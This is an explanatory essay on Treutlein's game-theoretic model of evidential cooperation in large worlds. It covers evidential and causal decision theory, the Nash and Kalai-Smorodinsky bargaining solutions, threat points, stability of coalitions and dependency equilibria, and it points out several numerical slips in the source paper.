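# Treutlein's formal model of evidential cooperation in large worlds

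## The argument that the model formalises

Evidential cooperation in large worlds (ECL) is the idea that agents who can never affect one another may still gain by serving one another's values, because each agent's choice is evidence about what similar agents choose. The idea comes from decision theory, the study of how a rational agent should choose, and has mostly interested altruists who want to know where their effort does the most good. Oesterheld (2017), in *Multiverse-wide Cooperation via Correlated Decision Making*, first treated it at length, calling it "multiverse-wide superrationality". Treutlein (2023), in *Modeling evidential cooperation in large worlds*, turned it into a game-theoretic model whose players hold beliefs about one another and have to settle on a bargain, which by Treutlein's account nobody had done before.

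### Two identical programs

The simplest case is a prisoner's dilemma between two programs with the same source code. Each must cooperate or defect, and they cannot communicate. Each gets 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, it gets 3 and the other gets 0.

Standard game theory predicts that both programs will defect. Mutual defection is the game's only Nash equilibrium, so neither program can gain by changing only its own choice. But both would do better if both cooperated. Mutual cooperation, unlike mutual defection, is Pareto optimal, which means that neither program can do better without the other doing worse.

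Suppose a program must choose whether to cooperate or defect against a twin that runs the same code. Under causal decision theory (CDT), an agent counts only what its act would cause. The program's act can't affect the twin's choice, so the program assigns a fixed probability *q* to the twin cooperating. Cooperating is then worth 2*q* and defecting 1 + 2*q*, so defecting is better by 1 whatever *q* is.

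Evidential decision theory (EDT) is the view that one should choose the act with the highest expected utility conditional on performing it. Given that this program cooperates, its twin does too, and the payoff is 2. Given that it defects, the payoff is 1. The program therefore cooperates. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence*, a 2025 paper on how AI agents learn alongside one another, likewise treats an AI agent's cooperation with its copy as justified because the agent correctly expects the copy to match it.

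In *The Evidentialist's Wager*, MacAskill, Vallinder and colleagues describe EDT and CDT as both multiplying the value of each outcome by a probability and adding up the results. EDT uses the probability of the outcome given the act, whereas CDT uses the probability that the outcome would follow if the agent were to act that way.

Philosophers have not settled which probability is right, but more of them favour CDT. The usual test is Newcomb's problem, where a reliable predictor has put money in an opaque box only if she predicted that you would leave a second box alone. In a survey that Oesterheld cites, about 30 percent of professional philosophers took both boxes, as CDT recommends, and about 20 percent took only the opaque one. CDT can still support cooperation if an agent commits to it early enough. Someone who learns tonight that a machine will copy her tomorrow has a causal reason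 to commit to cooperating now, because her commitment will affect what her copies do. She has no such reason to cooperate with strangers in distant galaxies, because her commitment doesn't affect them.

Douglas Hofstadter, writing in *Scientific American* in 1983, argued that cooperation doesn't require copies. In Oesterheld's version of Hofstadter's game, twenty people each receive a letter. Answering "C" gives every other player $2, and answering "D" gives the sender $5. Each player gets $38 if everyone answers C and $5 if everyone answers D. Hofstadter thought that if the players are all rational and face the same question, whatever reasoning leads one to an answer will lead the others to it too, so each should pick the answer that is best when all pick it. He called this superrationality. When he tried a similar game on friends and colleagues, fourteen defected and six cooperated, some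 of the six for reasons unrelated to the argument.

### From twins to a large universe

Oesterheld's argument carries this reasoning to agents nobody on Earth will ever meet. In outline:

1. The universe is very large and contains a vast number of civilisations.
2. Some of their inhabitants make decisions in ways that resemble ours.
3. Some of these agents have values other than ours, and care what happens outside their own region.
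4. So everyone could do better by their own values if each served a mixture of everyone's.
5. Our choosing to do so is evidence that they choose to do so.

The claim that the universe is large is the least contested part of the argument. Oesterheld points to a spatially infinite cosmos, which the physicist Max Tegmark describes as the simplest and most popular model, and to more exotic options such as the many-worlds interpretation of quantum mechanics. Treutlein calls each causally disconnected region a universe and all of them together the multiverse, regardless of which physical theory is correct.

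Cooperation is much harder to justify when the players merely resemble each other. Oesterheld doubts that people on Earth correlate strongly enough for superrationality to matter much between them, partly because we already know so much about one another. In a variant of the letter game, a postal worker with an excellent record tells you that eighteen of the nineteen others will defect. Your own choice then gives you almost no new evidence about theirs, so the argument for cooperating fails. *When to take one box, when to take two*, a 2026 defence of the causal answer, concludes that defecting is correct when each player knows little about how the other decides. This conclusion doesn't apply to identical programs, but it does bear on ECL, because aliens are not our twins and we know very little about how they think.

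When agents resemble each other less, cooperating must bring a larger benefit to be worthwhile. Suppose two agents can each either give the other a gift or keep something for themselves. If they always choose alike, giving is better whenever the gift is worth more than what they could have kept. If each is only 80 percent likely to match the other, giving raises the chance of receiving the gift from 20 to 80 percent, so the gift must be worth at least 1/0.6, or five thirds, of what they could have kept.

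Oesterheld replies to the worry about weak correlation by pointing out that there are a great many agents. If a billion of them correlate with us so loosely that our cooperating makes each just 1 percentage point more likely to cooperate, we should still expect ten million more cooperators. Oesterheld does not think there could be as many agents who tend to do the opposite of what we do. If cooperation is scored as 1 and defection as 0, the average covariance between pairs among *n* agents can be as high as 1/4 but never lower than −1/(4(*n* − 1)), which is practically zero for large *n*. With three agents, for example, if A always does the opposite of B and B always does the opposite of C, then A and C agree. Oesterheld grants that this argument isn't decisive, since it depends on how likely one thought the various covariances were to begin with.

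Different values matter because agents who already want the same things have little to trade. Oesterheld argues that a decision theory is a way of pursuing goals and doesn't supply them, so even a group of pure sadists could reason superrationally about how to get more torture. *Commenting on MSR, Part 1*, a plain-language introduction from the Center on Long-Term Risk, notes that someone who wants apples and someone who wants money can face the same decision problem. It also warns that it is "far from a trivial assumption" that our choices predict those of agents who reason like us but want different things. That warning seems right, as this assumption has less evidence behind it than any other part of the argument.

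Trade also requires the agents to care about states of the world, including those in distant places, since an agent who cares only about what happens in its own region has nothing to gain from anything done elsewhere. The agents must also be able to form some idea of one another's values and have some means of serving them.

Where those conditions hold, gains from trade can come from diminishing returns. Oesterheld imagines someone who cares only about reducing suffering, in a world with very little suffering left. That person can add 1 unit to their own goal or 100 units to the goals of agents elsewhere who also value art, science and happy lives. Somewhere else, an art lover lives in a world with plenty of art and a great deal of suffering. If each works on what the other cares about, both do better by their own values. Treutlein uses "gains from trade" to mean the difference between what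 an agent expects under the compromise and what it expects under the default.

### No need for repayment

In ordinary cooperation you help people who can help you back, but this argument applies even when the agent you help has no way of helping you. Oesterheld illustrates this with six players in a circle. Each can give $5 to the next player or take $2. Nobody can repay the player who helped them. But if they all reason alike, a player who gives has reason to expect $5 from the player behind, which is more than the $2 they gave up.

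The circle can even become a line, so long as nobody knows their place in it. Once they do know, the first player sees that there is nobody behind and keeps the $2, the second works this out and does the same, and the defection spreads down the line. (Players who had committed themselves before learning their positions would escape this.)

In ECL, an agent should therefore help whichever cooperators it can help with the least sacrifice, expecting that others, perhaps entirely different ones, are doing the same for its values. If it left out cooperators who can't help it in return, that would be evidence that others leave it out on similar grounds. Oesterheld allows agents to exclude only those who don't cooperate superrationally at all, and cooperators lose nothing if everyone adopts that rule.

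### A calculation and a compromise

In section 2.7 of the paper, Oesterheld works out when helping others is better than helping oneself. There are *n* agents with perfectly correlated decisions and unrelated goals. Each can produce *s* units of value for itself, or *h* units for each of *k* randomly chosen members of the group. If we choose to help, all *n* agents do, and each has a *k*/*n* chance of picking us, so we can expect to receive *n* × (*k*/*n*) × *h* = *kh* units. Helping is therefore better whenever *kh* is greater than *s*. For example, if each agent can give 2 units to each of three recipients or 5 units to itself, we can expect 6 units from helping and 5 from not helping. The result doesn't depend on the size of the group or on how many uncorrelated agents defect.

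Oesterheld calls the assumptions unrealistic and adds that many weak correlations would have similar implications. This holds only if many agents share our values. If nobody does, and our helping makes each other agent just 1 percentage point likelier to help, *kh* has to be about a hundred times *s*. Adding agents doesn't change this, because each new helper is also another agent who could be helped. If many agents do share our values, our choice is weak evidence about what they give up as well as about what others give us. The expected losses and gains then shrink together, and with enough such agents the original condition applies again. The result therefore depends on how many agents hold which values, which the calculation doesn't include.

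Real compromises are also lopsided, which section 2.8 illustrates with an example about cakes. One player has a strawberry cake and a vanilla cake and likes vanilla twice as much. Another has three vanilla cakes and likes strawberry four times as much. A third has one strawberry cake and no preference. Many ways of sharing the six cakes leave all three better off, and players who can't talk have no obvious way to pick the same one.

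Oesterheld proposes that everyone adopt a single compromise utility function and maximise it in their own part of the multiverse. By a theorem going back to the economist John Harsanyi, this compromise must be a weighted sum of the individual utility functions if it never ranks option A below option B when nobody prefers B to A. Multiplying all of a person's utilities by 100 doesn't change their preferences but gives them 100 times the weight in the sum, so the functions first have to be normalised, or put on a common scale. Oesterheld rejects the common method of scaling each function to run from 0 to 1, because it can leave some agents worse off than they would be with no compromise. Oesterheld would rather that everyone gain equally, and finds it promising to scale the functions so that they have equal variance. Treutlein keeps the weighted sum but argues against using normalisation to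 arrive at it.

By this point Oesterheld has defined a game, with players, actions and utility functions, but has not specified what each player believes about who else exists and what they can do, or given a worked-out reason for choosing one compromise over the others. Oesterheld acknowledges this gap, calling superrational game theory "largely unexplored".

### If you doubt EDT

A convinced causal decision theorist would see no practical point in any of this, but two works present arguments that someone who only leans towards causal decision theory should still consider the idea. One of them, Treutlein's *Three wagers for multiverse-wide superrationality* (2018), uses a simple model with variables for correlations, gains from trade and the number of cooperators to outline reasons to bet on the idea having practical implications.

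MacAskill and colleagues give the more general argument. They rewrite Newcomb's problem for an altruist. One box holds a single dose of a life-saving cure, and the second holds ten doses if a predictor, who is 99 percent reliable, foresaw that you would take only the second box. Under EDT, taking only that box saves 8.8 more lives in expectation, while under CDT, taking both saves 1 more. Someone with 1 percent credence in EDT and 99 percent in CDT should take both, unless something multiplies the stakes under EDT by 11.25. If your choice makes each correlated agent elsewhere 1 percentage point likelier to choose the same way, 1,025 such agents are enough to do this. The stakes under CDT stay the same, because you don't cause any of their choices.

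The argument assumes that people who are unsure between decision theories ought to hedge, and MacAskill and colleagues admit that this leads to a regress, because one can be just as unsure about the rule for hedging. The argument also works only for altruists, who value doses that reach strangers. It gives them a reason to take EDT's advice seriously, but it doesn't show whether trade with distant agents would produce any gains.

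### The report and its assumptions

Treutlein began the report in 2018, on a summer research fellowship at the Centre for Effective Altruism, and that summer publicly asked for reasons why the idea might be irrelevant or might not work. Treutlein wanted to build a simple model that included the uncertainties that matter most for gains from trade. Most of the work was done in 2018, but Treutlein finished and published the report in 2023. By then the idea was called evidential cooperation in large worlds (ECL). The Center on Long-Term Risk keeps a list of work on ECL, but says in its *Overview* that ECL is not currently one of its research priorities.

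The model assumes EDT. Treutlein thinks the analysis also applies to other decision theories that account for the link between similar agents' decisions, but doesn't argue for this. The paper also sets aside the question of how anyone could tell whether two agents' decisions depend on each other. The model further assumes that there are finitely many agents, that utilities are finite, and that each agent makes a single decision and is bound by it. The last assumption is reasonable if agents can commit themselves, or if they never learn enough about their place in the multiverse to want to back out.

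The two assumptions about finiteness are hard to maintain in an infinite universe, which Treutlein considers the likeliest kind to be big enough for ECL. If the total value in the world is infinite whatever anyone does, adding up value can't rank one act above another. MacAskill and colleagues show that one proposed solution, comparing acts by their expected value within larger and larger regions of space and time, preserves their wager, though it conflicts with other principles that are hard to give up. Treutlein expects that a solution for infinite utilities wouldn't change the model's conclusions, but is less confident about allowing infinitely many agents. There is probably a continuum of agents, with values that vary gradually. Sorting them into finitely many kinds might give roughly the same model, or the general case might raise new kinds of problems.

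## How the model picks a compromise

An agent that accepts the argument so far still has to choose among the many possible compromises. Treutlein treats this choice as a bargaining problem, a game in which the players either agree on an outcome or all get a default outcome, called the disagreement point.

Treutlein treats the choice of a compromise as a bargaining problem, although nobody makes offers in ECL. The main defence is that the agents still have to arrive at some compromise, and bargaining theory studies how to choose one. A solution that follows from a few plausible axioms may also be one that distant agents would find independently. It could then serve as a Schelling point, an option that people who can't communicate choose because they expect each other to choose it. Treutlein presents this as a judgement about psychology and doesn't support it with game-theoretic analysis. The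 model starts with players who know each other's values and options, and adds uncertainty later.

### Adding up universes

Many of the results assume additive separability, which means that an agent's total utility is the sum of what each universe contributes. The assumption holds for someone who wants as many happy lives as possible, because a happy life in one universe adds the same amount whatever happens in the others.

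Average utilitarianism, which ranks worlds by their average wellbeing, does not fit the separability assumption. Creating a person with a wellbeing of 5 raises the average if it was 3 and lowers it if it was 7, so the value of what one civilisation does depends on all the others. The assumption also excludes anyone who thinks a good matters less the more of it the multiverse contains. Treutlein accepts these exclusions because separability makes the problem much easier. Each player's options become a list of the utilities the player can produce for everyone, and the total outcome is the sum of the players' choices.

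### Alice and Bob

Treutlein's first example has two players. Alice has 10 units of some resource and Bob has 5, and each can spend them on Alice's goals or on Bob's. Every unit spent on Alice's goals gives her 1 unit of utility. Bob has diminishing returns in each universe, where *r* units spent on his goals give him √(2*r*). If Alice spends *A* units and Bob spends *B* units on Alice's goals, Alice gets *A* + *B* and Bob gets √(2(10 − *A*)) + √(2(5 − *B*)).

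By default, Alice and Bob each spend everything on their own goals, which gives Alice 10 and Bob √10, or about 3.16. Both could do better. Nobody in Alice's universe has spent anything on Bob's goals, so the first unit spent on them there would give him 1.41, while the last unit he spends in his own universe gives him only 0.33. If each spent one unit on the other's goals instead, Alice would still get 10 and Bob would get 4.24.

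The Nash bargaining solution is the outcome that maximises the product of the players' gains over the disagreement point. With the default as the disagreement point, this product is (Alice's utility − 10) × (Bob's utility − √10). It is largest at *A* ≈ 8.15 and *B* ≈ 3.15, which gives Alice a utility of about 11.31 and Bob about 3.84.

Alice has twice as much to spend as Bob, but both spend the same amount on Bob's goals, about 1.85 units. At that level, an extra unit would help Bob equally in either universe. If Alice were spending less on Bob's goals than Bob was, she could spend slightly more on his goals and he could spend slightly more on hers, and both would gain.

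In the Nash solution, Alice and Bob both maximise Alice's utility plus about 1.92 times Bob's. Theorem 6 generalises this, using the weighted sums Oesterheld proposed. Treutlein proves that under additive separability, the outcome is Pareto optimal if all players use the same positive weights. If the boundaries of what each player can produce are smooth and the players' weights differ in more than overall scale, the outcome is not Pareto optimal.

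Suppose Alice gives Bob's utility a weight of 1 and Bob gives it a weight of 3. Alice then spends 0.5 units on Bob and he spends 4.5 on himself, so she gets 10 and he gets 4. If each had spent 2.5 units on Bob, Alice would still have got 10, but Bob would have got 4.47. So agents who all sincerely want to compromise will waste some of the gains if they weight one another differently, although slightly different weights can be harmless where a boundary has a kink. Treutlein leaves open how much they would lose.

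Even when players use the same weights, the weights sometimes don't determine what each player should do. For example, two players might each be able to produce any pair of utilities that adds up to 1, with both getting 0 by default. Every choice then maximises the unweighted sum. If player 1 produces 2 for itself and −1 for player 2, while player 2 produces 0.5 for each, player 2 ends up with −0.5. Treutlein considers this unlikely in practice, because both players' boundaries would need straight stretches with exactly the same slope. In that case, an even split would still be an obvious choice.

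### The trouble with normalising

Theorem 6 doesn't determine which weights to use. In *Statistical normalization methods in interpersonal and intertheoretic comparisons* (2020), William MacAskill, Owen Cotton-Barratt and Toby Ord defend Oesterheld's method of scaling utility functions to equal variance on the grounds that it gives everyone an equal say.

Treutlein objects that an equal say can leave someone worse off than no compromise. In the paper's example, two players both get 0 by default. Player 1 can lower its own utility by 1 to raise player 2's by 3. Player 2's only alternative to the default lowers its own utility by 1 and player 1's by 3. The two utility functions have the same variance across the four possible outcomes, so normalising doesn't change their relative scale. The sum is highest when only player 1 departs from the default, which leaves player 1 with −1 and player 2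 with 3. If player 1 can predict this, it has no reason to take part.

The problem also arises when both players could gain from a deal, so it can't be solved just by leaving out players who, like player 1 here, have nothing to gain. Suppose player 2 gets a third option, which raises player 1's payoff by 0.2 and lowers player 2's by 0.1. Both would benefit if player 2 took this option and player 1 made its sacrifice with a probability of 10 percent. With equal-variance weights, the compromise still requires player 1 to make the sacrifice every time, leaving it with −0.8. Having the agents decide before they know much about their situation doesn't help either. As Treutlein points out, they would still have some beliefs about it, and would refuse a deal that looked bad given those beliefs.

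Treutlein therefore prefers to pick the outcome directly and work out the weights from it afterwards.

### The case for the Nash solution

Five axioms single out the Nash solution:

- No player ends up below the disagreement point.
- The outcome is Pareto optimal.
- Multiplying a player's utilities by a positive number, or adding a constant to them, makes no difference to what the players do.
- Swapping the players' labels makes no difference to what each of them gets.
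- If some options that the players would not have chosen become unavailable, the players still choose the same outcome.

Nash (1950) gave a short proof for two players in *The Bargaining Problem*. He set the disagreement point to zero and rescaled the utilities so that the point with the largest product of utilities is (1, 1). No available point has utilities that add up to more than 2, because some point on the line between it and (1, 1) would then have a product greater than 1. So all the available points fit inside a square that is symmetric between the players and has one side on the line where the utilities add up to 2. If every point in the square were available, the players would choose (1, 1), since it is the only Pareto optimal point that gives both players the same utility. By the last axiom, they still choose it when only the original points are available.

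With more players, the economist Terje Lensberg's stability axiom can replace the last axiom. It requires that if some players' payoffs stay fixed and the others renegotiate, they reach the same result as before. Treutlein finds this very appealing. Models of the bargaining process also support the Nash solution. If two players take turns making offers and each refusal carries some risk of ending the talks, the equilibrium approaches the Nash solution as that risk shrinks to zero.

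*Other Solutions to Nash's Bargaining Problem* (Kalai and Smorodinsky, 1975) derives the best-known rival from a different set of axioms for two players. This solution scales each player's utility so that the disagreement point is 0 and the player's best available outcome is 1, then raises everyone's scaled utility equally until no further increase is possible. Players whose best available outcome is better therefore gain more, which the solution's supporters consider fairer. Treutlein replies that without a common currency such as money, we can't generally judge whether the players' gains are equal.

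Treutlein's main objection concerns players who share the same values. Players 1 and 2 want the same thing and start with 2 units each, while player 3 wants something else and starts with 1. They have one more unit to divide between the two goals. The Kalai-Smorodinsky solution splits it evenly, giving (2.5, 2.5, 1.5), even though two of the three players are on the same side. The Nash solution gives about (2.67, 2.67, 1.33), so the shared goal gets two thirds. (Treutlein's text has 2.3 for player 3, which can't be right with only one unit to divide.)

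This objection depends on how one counts players. If players 1 and 2 counted as one player, the Nash solution would also split the unit evenly. Treutlein's preference makes sense if each civilisation should count separately, but the axioms don't determine what counts as a player.

Treutlein also thinks the Nash solution is more likely to be a Schelling point, because it is simple and has more support from axioms and models of negotiation. Google Scholar searches for the Nash solution found more than ten times as many papers, though Treutlein admits that Nash's fame and early start may explain some of this. The formula's simplicity is better evidence, since aliens with mathematics could plausibly discover it too, though it is much harder to say whether they would adopt it.

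### What happens if there is no deal

The Nash solution depends on the disagreement point, and in ECL it isn't obvious what that should be, because the players don't negotiate. One natural choice is the Nash equilibrium, in which each player pursues its own values. Nash proposed another in *Two-Person Cooperative Games*, where each player chooses what it would do if there were no agreement, with the aim of getting a better agreement. Treutlein calls the result the threat point.

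A prisoner's dilemma with one extra option shows the difference. Each player gets 4 if both cooperate and 3 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the other gets 2. Player 2 can also choose a harmful action, which gives player 2 a payoff of 2 and gives player 1 −4 if player 1 cooperates or −3 if player 1 defects. If mutual defection is the disagreement point, the Nash solution is mutual cooperation, with 4 for each.

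Now suppose player 2 threatens the harmful action. Player 1's best reply is to defect, so the disagreement point becomes (−3, 2). Compared with mutual defection, carrying out the threat would cost player 2 only 1 unit, but it would cost player 1 six. From this starting point the Nash solution has player 1 always cooperate and player 2 defect three quarters of the time, for payoffs of (2.5, 4.75). Player 1 now gets less than the 3 it would have got from mutual defection. (Treutlein prints the result as (5.5, 2.75), which gives the players' gains over the threat point instead of their payoffs.)

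Treutlein doubts that threats should matter much in ECL. People often can't credibly commit to carrying them out, and it seems reasonable for rational agents to refuse to give in to them. But Treutlein doesn't rule them out, because agents who choose a compromise by imagining a negotiation might imagine threats as well.

Diffractor, a pseudonymous writer on bargaining theory, argues in *Less Threat-Dependent Bargaining Solutions?? (3/2)* that solutions based on threats reward people for inventing new ways to hurt each other. Suppose you acquire a way of harming me that I would pay $1,000 to avoid and that you don't care about using. If we split the gains evenly, starting from the threat point, I owe you $500 for leaving me alone. Diffractor suggests using a fallback that each player would want to carry out if talks failed. One reader objected that an agent choosing its policy in advance may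 do best by committing to something harmful, such as never swerving in a game of chicken, in which case it would carry out the threat.

In 2022 Diffractor proposed the ROSE value, short for "random-order surplus extraction". Treutlein doesn't cover it but suggests reviewing it in future work. The ROSE value averages over the orders in which players could move. Whoever moves first assumes that the others will respond in their own interest, and gives them just enough to do something that benefits the group more. A player gains nothing from being able to destroy another's utility regardless of what the other does. A player can still gain from threatening to punish only some of the other's responses, but the gain depends on what the player could get from the threat, not on how much harm it would do. Some bargaining problems have more than one ROSE solution, so distant agents might still fail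 to pick the same one.

### When a smaller group can do better

A bargaining model assumes that either everyone agrees or nobody does. In ECL, some of the agents could compromise among themselves and ignore the rest, so Treutlein wants a compromise that no group would prefer to leave. The compromises that meet this condition form the core.

The Nash solution can be unstable because some players may gain more by cooperating only with each other. In one of Treutlein's examples, players 1 and 2 can each produce 3 units for themselves, 2.5 for each of the two of them, or 2 for each of the three players. Player 3 can produce 3 for itself or 0.5 each for players 1 and 2. They all get 3 if they act alone. The Nash solution gives them (4.33, 4.33, 5.67), so player 3 gains the most while doing nothing for the others. Players 1 and 2 would get 5 each by cooperating only with each other, so they would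 leave both the Nash solution and the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution for (5, 5, 3), which is stable.

Leaving player 3 out conflicts with Oesterheld's rule against excluding other cooperators. But players 1 and 2 know exactly who can help whom, so they don't need to worry that others will exclude them on similar grounds. Real agents know far less about their position, which gives them more reason to follow the rule.

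In another example, no outcome is stable if each group of players expects everyone outside it to go back to the Nash equilibrium. Players 1 and 2 can pursue their separate goals, which happens to benefit player 3, or a shared goal, which doesn't. They can also do something that helps all three. Player 3 always produces 5 units for itself.

| What players 1 and 2 do | Player 1 | Player 2 | Player 3 |
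|---|---|---|---|
| Pursue their separate goals | 5 | 5 | 15 |
| Pursue their shared goal | 8 | 8 | 5 |
| Help all three | 6 | 6 | 17 |

Helping all three is better for everyone than the Nash equilibrium in the first row. But players 1 and 2 would leave that deal together to get 8 each. Player 3 expects them to return to their separate goals if it walks away, so it won't accept less than 15. A stable outcome must also give at least 8 to either player 1 or player 2, or they would leave together. The other must get at least 5, which it could get by acting alone. No outcome is stable, because players 1 and 2 need at least 13 between them but can have at most about 12.67 if player 3 gets 15.

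The problem is player 3's expectation, since players 1 and 2 have no reason to return to their separate goals when they can get 8 each from the shared one. Treutlein takes this as a strong argument against using the Nash equilibrium as the disagreement point.

Theorem 65 shows that a stable outcome always exists under additive separability if players have more cautious expectations. Each group assumes that outsiders may form any groups they like and choose any Pareto optimal compromise within them, even the one worst for the original group. But it doesn't assume that outsiders will do harm just to punish it.

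The proof uses a theorem by the economist Herbert Scarf, which guarantees a stable outcome if all the players together can match what overlapping groups of them can achieve separately. Suppose there are three players, and each pair could secure certain payoffs for its two members. Each player belongs to two pairs, so it can put half its effort into what it would do in each. Because utilities add up across universes, the combined efforts give every player at least those payoffs.

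Treutlein then proposes a new disagreement point, at which each player gets the most it could secure alone under the same cautious expectations. Every stable outcome gives each player at least this much, so some stable compromise is always compatible with it. But the Nash solution from this point isn't necessarily stable, although Treutlein presents it as a way to guarantee stability. In the first of the three-player examples, the proposed point is (3, 3, 3), the same as the Nash equilibrium, so players 1 and 2 would still leave. In the example in the table, the point is (5, 5, 5). The Nash solution is then (7, 7, 11), but players 1 and 2 can still get 8 each without player 3.

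Treutlein also mentions that starting from a disagreement point in the core guarantees stability, because the Nash solution can then only match or improve on a stable outcome. But the core can contain many outcomes, and agents who can't communicate would have to start from the same one.

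## What agents believe about each other and how much they gain

Alice and Bob know each other's goals and resources, but we don't know what distant civilisations value or what they could do for us. Treutlein therefore adapts a method that John Harsanyi developed in the 1960s for games in which players are unsure what the others want.

### Types and beliefs

Each universe holds one player, a civilisation capable of ECL. A player's type consists of its values and its options for serving each set of values. All players start with the same probabilities for the types (a common prior), and then each learns its own type. The belief *p*(*t′*|*t*) is the probability that a player of type *t* assigns to any given other player having type *t′*.

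Learning your own type can change what you expect of others. Suppose that either three quarters of civilisations value art and the rest value knowledge, or the reverse, and that both possibilities are equally likely. A civilisation that finds itself valuing art should think the first possibility three times as likely as the second. It should therefore give any other civilisation a 62.5 percent chance of valuing art. Likewise, a civilisation that values knowledge should give any other a 62.5 percent chance of valuing knowledge. Although both began with the same information, each now thinks its own values are more common.

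Treutlein assumes additive separability and treats players of the same type as interchangeable. Write *b*(*t′*→*t*) for the utility that one player of type *t′* produces for type *t* under a compromise *b*. With *n* players, type *t* expects

*b*(*t*→*t*) + (*n* − 1) × Σ *p*(*t′*|*t*) × *b*(*t′*→*t*),

where the sum runs over all types, including *t* itself. The first term is what the player does for itself, and the rest is what it expects from everyone else. In a large multiverse the first term hardly matters.

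Now let *a* be the default, in which each player serves only its own values. When *n* is large, type *t* gains from moving to the compromise if

Σ *p*(*t′*|*t*) × [*b*(*t′*→*t*) − *a*(*t′*→*t*)] ≥ *p*(*t*|*t*) × [*a*(*t*→*t*) − *b*(*t*→*t*)],

where the sum covers only the other types. (The two sides are equal if *t* merely breaks even.) The left side is what *t* gains when the other types switch. The right side is what *t* loses when players of its own type switch. Treutlein's introduction prints the difference on the left the wrong way round, which would count help from others as a loss, but the later derivation has it right.

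The loss is weighted by *p*(*t*|*t*) because a player that makes a sacrifice should expect everyone who shares its values to make the same one. Oesterheld's calculation left this out. Suppose a player thinks 60 percent of the others share its values, and each player of the other type would bring it 2 units by switching. It then expects to gain 0.8 units per other player, which is 40 percent of 2. The deal is worthwhile if the sacrifice is 1 unit, because the expected loss on the same scale is 0.6, but not if the sacrifice is 1.5 units, because the expected loss is then 0.9.

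### Equilibrium when choices are linked

A compromise can benefit everyone even if no individual has reason to carry it out. In a Nash equilibrium, each player takes the others' choices as fixed. Under additive separability, a player's choice then matters only through its effects in its own universe, so each player serves its own values there and the result is the default.

The game theorist Robert Aumann proposed correlated equilibrium, which allows the players' choices to be linked. A device picks a combination of actions at random and shows each player only its own action. This is an equilibrium if no player can gain by disobeying the device. But a player considering whether to disobey still assumes that doing so gives no evidence about what the others do, so both players still defect in the prisoner's dilemma.

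The philosopher Spohn (2007), in *Dependency Equilibria*, changed that assumption. A dependency equilibrium is a joint belief about everyone's actions under which each action taken has the highest expected utility conditional on taking it. Every player therefore does what EDT recommends, given this shared belief. Spohn had thought of the concept 24 years earlier but put it aside because it seemed "of doubtful sense".

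In the two programs' prisoner's dilemma, each player gets 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 3 and the other gets 0. Suppose each player is equally likely to cooperate or defect. A player who cooperates thinks the other has a 75 percent chance of cooperating, and a player who defects thinks the chance is 25 percent. Cooperating is then worth 0.75 × 2 = 1.5, and defecting is worth 0.25 × 3 + 0.75 × 1 = 1.5. Because neither action is better, these beliefs form a dependency equilibrium. Spohn found a similar equilibrium for every probability of cooperation from 0 to 1. The best one for both players is certain cooperation.

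Two players' actions can't each cause the other, but Spohn argues that they can still be correlated through a common cause in whatever shaped both players' decision situations. Civilisations in separate universes have no shared history of that kind, so Treutlein relies on the similarity of their decision procedures instead.

### When more players make cooperation worthwhile

Treutlein's main example is a prisoner's dilemma with two equally likely types. A player can cooperate, which produces 2 units for each type, or defect, which produces 3 for its own type and nothing for the other.

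If the choices of all *n* players are perfectly correlated, a cooperator gets 2 units from itself and 2 from each of the others, for a total of 2*n*. A defector gets 3 from itself and an average of 1.5 from each of the others, because half of them are likely to share its values, for a total of 1.5*n* + 1.5. With two players, defecting yields 4.5 and cooperating yields 4. With three, both yield 6, and with four or more, cooperating yields more.

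It may seem odd that two perfectly correlated players should defect when two identical programs should cooperate. The difference is that the other player here might share your values, in which case you would rather it defected too. With more players, the sacrifice in your own universe becomes a smaller part of the total. (Treutlein gives payoffs of 22 and 18 for "10 players", but these figures fit a player with ten others. Ten players in all would get 20 or 16.5.)

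In this example, cooperating makes sense only if the two types are strongly correlated. If players of the same type always act alike, a player in a game with ten others should cooperate only if doing so makes the other type at least 60 percentage points more likely to cooperate. This threshold falls towards 50 points as the number of players grows, but never below it. It would be lower if players of the same type were also only loosely correlated, because a cooperator would then expect fewer of them to make the same sacrifice.

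### What the folk theorem permits

Spohn proved for two players that a combination of actions is a dependency equilibrium if it is at least as good for both as some Nash equilibrium. Treutlein extends the result to many players, to players who are unsure of one another's types, and to actions that vary continuously, such as how much to give. Any compromise that leaves every type at least as well off as the default is therefore a dependency equilibrium, including the Nash bargaining solution when the default is the disagreement point. Treutlein calls this result a folk theorem, after similar results about repeated games.

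The proof depends on what an agent would believe if it did something it was certain not to do. Ordinary conditional probability is undefined here because it would require dividing by zero. Spohn's definition avoids this by giving every action at least a tiny probability and letting the probabilities of the unexpected ones shrink to zero. The proof chooses these probabilities so that an agent who departs from the compromise expects all the others to follow the default. It can then get at most its default payoff. The compromise gives it at least that much, so it has no reason to depart.

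In a repeated game, the other players can see a defection and punish it. In Treutlein's model, agents can't observe each other, and an agent's departure from the compromise is only evidence that the others are departing from it too.

The theorem requires only that such a belief be possible, and the belief used in the proof is strange. A civilisation that gave 1 percent less than the compromise required would have to conclude that the others were giving nothing. It seems at least as natural to expect the others to give 1 percent less too, and the theorem gives no reason to prefer the first belief.

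Almost any improvement on the default is therefore a dependency equilibrium, and so is the default itself. The deal that player 2 secured with a threat in the earlier example also qualifies, although it leaves player 1 worse off than mutual defection. Player 1 might believe that if it departed from the deal, player 2 would be carrying out the threat. The concept allows for cooperation but gives no reason to expect it, or to expect one compromise over another.

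All of this depends on the link between the players' choices. Treutlein proves that if their actions are independent, including in the beliefs with tiny probabilities, every dependency equilibrium is a Nash equilibrium. Under additive separability, the default is then the only equilibrium, regardless of how many players there are or how much they could gain.

*Geometry of Dependency Equilibria* (Portakal and Sturmfels, 2022) studies the equations that define dependency equilibria, which gives an idea of how many there are. For a typical game with three players and two options each, the solutions form a four-dimensional space, while at most two Nash equilibria have all three players randomising. By the paper's formula, the space would have 1,013 dimensions for ten players with two options each. Spohn had called computing dependency equilibria "a messy business", but software described in *The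 GameTheory package for Macaulay2* (2025) can produce the equations for a given game.

Cooperation with certainty is a special case because it gives some actions a probability of zero. Portakal and Windisch (2024), in *Dependency equilibria*, found that mutual cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma is still a dependency equilibrium. Their definition is broader than Spohn's and also admits the outcome in which one player cooperates and the other defects. Spohn's definition excludes that outcome because the cooperator would do better by defecting whatever the other did. *Elliptic curves in game theory* (2025) mentions a stricter definition under which some Nash equilibria no longer qualify. Which outcomes qualify therefore depends partly on how the definition treats actions with probability zero, and the folk theorem relies on this treatment.

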